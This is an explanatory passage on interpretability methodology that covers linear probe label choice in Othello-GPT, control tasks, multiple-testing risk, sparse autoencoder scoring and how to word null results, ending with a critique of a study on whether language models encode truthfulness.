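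Easy cases can also hide a strong signal. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, study probes for social categories, such as gender, in a language model's activations. Researchers usually test these probes on sentences that all mention the category, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but most sentences in ordinary text don't mention it.

Suppose only 30% of sentences mention gender and the rest contain no clue to their label. AUROC compares random pairs of sentences, one from each category. In 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), neither sentence has a clue, so the probe can only guess. Even if it ranks all the other pairs correctly, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.51 + 0.49/2, or about 0.755. Even a perfect representation of gender would therefore get a mediocre score. Scoring only the sentences that mention gender would remove this limit, just as scoring only occupied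 squares does in Othello.

A high probe score can also be uninformative. Garg examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores don't show whether the model represents the attributes.

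### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

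A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang cut the layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real task was 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6, so a small hidden layer is a sensible first choice when looking for a gap. In Othello, two hidden units per square would in principle be enough.

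Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that a control task with random tags is unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. It seems better to design the control around the shortcut a researcher is worried about.

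*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. For one control, the researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions tend to succeed, but not which states at a given position do. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC lead of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

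The same control would suit Othello. For each move number, a researcher would shuffle the boards among games, so that a position after 20 moves is labelled with the board from another game after 20 moves. The shuffled labels preserve everything that can be inferred from the move number, including how full the board is, the most common state of each square and, usually, whose turn it is. A probe trained on these labels should score about 62%, the score Nanda and colleagues got by always choosing the most common state.

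Against this control, relative labels would have a selectivity of about 37 points and absolute labels about 13. Most of the 13 points would come from recognising which squares are empty in a particular game, so the discs still need to be scored separately, even with a well-designed control task.

### The cost of trying many labels

Trying more labels makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. If a researcher tests 20 meaningless label schemes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

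Luck of this kind could not have produced the Othello result. Suppose a researcher had tried random rules that decide by coin toss, at each of the 59 move numbers, whether to swap the labels black and white. If the model stores only the relative labels, a linear probe can do well only if the rule mostly matches whose turn it is, or mostly matches the opposite. With a typical random rule, the probe would name about 55% of the discs correctly. The best of a thousand rules would match the turn, or its opposite, at about 43 of the 59 moves, and the probe would then get roughly 72% right, compared with 99% for the relative labels.

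Many results for language models are much closer to chance, so the number of attempts matters a lot. The simplest protection is to write down the candidate labels before training any probes, choose among them on one set of data, and test the chosen scheme once on another. Discarded schemes then cannot inflate the final score. Garg similarly recommends choosing the target and the simple inputs for the floor before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting all reasonable floors if there are several.

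In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) studied whether a language model represents the options it does not choose. He registered a criterion for success in advance and ran the probe once on a sealed test set of 293 pairs. The probe's accuracy was 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. He then tried other designs but labelled them exploratory, so readers can distinguish them from the registered test.

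A label can also be too easy to recover. In one exploratory design, a decoder that identified the model's chosen option could then identify the unchosen target by elimination, so a high score would not have been evidence that the model had represented the unchosen option.

In a later design, Sion tested pairs of situations with different correct answers. He first assumed that a guesser would get both right 25% of the time, but simulations showed that one who always gives different answers to the two situations can get both right 50% of the time. He corrected the chance level and changed the criterion before collecting the data. A new label scheme can also change the chance level, so researchers should recalculate the baseline for each scheme.

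A researcher who finds a labelling scheme that works should also report the schemes that failed, along with the layers and kinds of probe tried, because readers can't judge a single success without knowing how many attempts came before it. The failures also add information about the model. Relative labels showed that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, but only the failure of absolute labels showed that it doesn't also have a linear representation of squares as black or white.

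### Confirm the labels on new data and with an edit

Test data should come from whole games that the probe has not seen, because neighbouring positions in one game are nearly the same. It should also include positions where the candidate labels disagree. In Othello, the labels "the player about to move" and "the player with odd-numbered moves" differ only after a pass. Repeating the test on a separately trained model guards against labels that fit one network by accident. The relative labels passed this test within months.

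An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the probe's labels, so the last check is to edit the activations along the probe's direction. The edits need to cover both players' turns, because absolute and relative labels produce identical edits if only one player's turns are tested.

A researcher can also keep adjusting an intervention until it works. In his first edits, Nanda varied the strength between 0 and 16, moved from layer 4 to layer 3 when an edit failed, and judged the results case by case. He called this the weakest part of his investigation. Nanda and colleagues later ran the edits on a benchmark of 1,000 cases, which is much more convincing. It is generally good practice to choose the layer and strength on one set of positions and report the results on another.

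### Do methods without labels avoid the problem?

One way to avoid the difficulty of choosing labels is to use a sparse autoencoder, which learns features without them. If Othello-GPT stores "D4 is mine" as a direction, an autoencoder might find that direction without being given the label.

A 2024 report cited by Cao and colleagues found features for only 9 of 180 board states, all of them for empty squares. Changing the autoencoder and the layer raised the count to 33. The report used a separately trained and less accurate Othello model, but its main limitation may have been how it counted features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* explains that a feature counted only if it accurately classified one state of one square by itself. It had to be active in most positions where the square had that state, and in few others.

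Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT and scored them in two ways. Coverage finds the feature that best matches each state of each square and averages those features' F1 scores. Reconstruction keeps every feature that is right at least 95% of the time when it indicates a particular state, even if the feature is rarely active, and combines these features to predict the board. Empty squares don't count in either score.

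| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on Othello-GPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A feature that is active only when D4, D5 and D6 are all mine shows why the two scores differ so much. It is a poor detector of "D4 is mine", because it misses every position where D4 is mine but D5 is not. But whenever it is active, it correctly gives the state of three squares. An autoencoder with many such features would do badly on coverage and well on reconstruction. So it can be accurate to report that sparse autoencoders miss most of the board, going by coverage, and also that they recover nearly all of it, going by reconstruction.

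Both scores also depend on the labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that the features usually describe the board from the point of view of the player to move, so they used only positions where White was to move, which made "white" and "mine" mean the same thing. If they had used both players' turns and scored the features against black and white, a perfect feature for "D4 is mine" would have indicated a black disc on Black's turns and a white one on White's. It would have been right about "black" only around half of the time, far below the 95% threshold, so the reconstruction would have discarded it even though the autoencoder had found a correct feature.

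Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions". The type of autoencoder can also affect the result. Cao and colleagues used eight types to detect illegal moves, and only some did better than the raw activations, which had an AUROC of about 0.68. The best reached about 0.75. If one type has no feature for a concept, another might.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* argues that autoencoders identify an Othello model's features more robustly and separate them better than linear probes, which mainly find whatever helps with classification. Linear probes are clearly better at recovering the board, as expected, since they are trained on the correct board states. Autoencoders seem more useful for suggesting labels. A researcher could use one to find many features that track black discs on some turns and white discs on others, which is the same clue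 Nanda got from neuron 1393. The researcher would still have to recognise the pattern and test the new labels with a probe.

### What a null result supports

A failed probe supports a conclusion only about the labels, layers, inputs and kind of probe that the researcher used. The 2022 paper could have reported that linear probes after each of the eight layers classified squares as black, white or empty with at most 80% accuracy on random games, compared with 73% on a network with random weights. That is still true, but the broader conclusion that the representation was essentially nonlinear was overturned within a few months.

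Lee, Canby and colleagues warn that a linear probe's failure doesn't necessarily mean the structure is absent, because a linear probe may be unable to recover it well. The Othello case calls for even more careful wording, since a linear probe could recover the structure well and failed only because the labels described it in the wrong terms.

A null result is stronger evidence if the same method works on something similar. In Othello-GPT, linear probes recognised empty squares almost perfectly even when they failed on colours, so the code and the training were not at fault. Sion required checks of this kind before interpreting one of his exploratory tests. The checks passed, and the probe then scored 0.521, where chance was 0.5 (p = 0.18). He still does not conclude that the model fails to represent the unchosen options, because failed detection "constrains a particular tested instrument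 and population".

The amount of data matters as well. Hai and Li point out that control tasks help to show whether a probe's success is trustworthy, but not whether its failure means anything. For that they calculate the smallest share of informative texts at which a test would be likely to notice a signal:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here n is the number of texts, and s is the distance between the two categories in the activations, relative to the spread within each. z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the error rates the researcher will accept. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.49. If s is 1, a test with 100 texts needs about half of them to be informative, while a test with 10,000 needs only about 5%. Below that share, Hai and Li say, a null result should be reported as "underpowered" rather than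 "unbiased".

Othello researchers have millions of positions, so low statistical power isn't a problem for them. But more data would not have made the linear probe work with the absolute labels, and a power calculation can't show whether the labels suit the model.

### A null result about truthfulness

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, drew a broad conclusion from a failure to separate true answers from false ones. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 short prompts based on facts from Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and sorted the answers into three groups: correct ("Honolulu"), wrong but based on something the model associates with the subject ("Chicago"), and wrong and unrelated to the subject ("Tokyo"). For LLaMA-3-8B, the groups contained 3,506, 1,406 and 7,381 answers.

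Activations for unrelated errors looked different from those for correct answers, and existing detectors could tell them apart. The model seemed to produce errors like "Chicago" by the same process as correct answers, and the detectors could not reliably separate the two. Cheang and colleagues concluded that "LLMs do not encode truthfulness in their internal states", only patterns of recall.

Some of their evidence could not have revealed a truth direction even if there were one. For example, the vectors for the subject of the prompt had almost the same average length for associated errors as for correct answers (a ratio of about 0.99), but average length is insensitive to a feature that changes sign. In Othello-GPT, turning a disc from "mine" to "theirs" reverses one component of the vector and should leave its length about the same, yet a linear probe can distinguish the two almost perfectly.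 Their two-dimensional map of the activations can similarly hide a difference along one direction among thousands. The detectors' failure is much better evidence against a truth direction than either of these results.

The labels "true" and "false" need the same scrutiny as "black" and "white" did. Cheang and colleagues labelled an answer true if it matched Wikidata, but a model trained to predict text has no access to that comparison. If it learned in training that Obama was born in Chicago, it has no basis for storing that answer differently from a correct one. A relative label would be whether the model also marks the answer true when asked in another way, such as a true-or-false question. Errors it marks false might be easy to separate from correct answers, even if errors it marks true are not. That would mean the model represents truth within the limits of what it has learned.

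It would also make sense to train a separate probe for each kind of fact, such as birthplaces and parents, and compare the probes' directions. With only 1,406 associated errors, some kinds might have too few examples for a clear result.

The practical warning that these detectors will miss many plausible errors still holds. But the general claim is hard to reconcile with the work of Poulis and colleagues, whose linear probes separated true from false statements in a closely related Llama model. Those statements were in the prompt, not generated by the model, so the results are compatible if each is limited to what was tested. The current title of the paper by Cheang and colleagues already makes a weaker claim, that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

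A wording that fits the evidence is "In LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on short factual prompts, the detectors we tested could not reliably separate answers that match Wikidata from wrong answers that the model associates with the subject."
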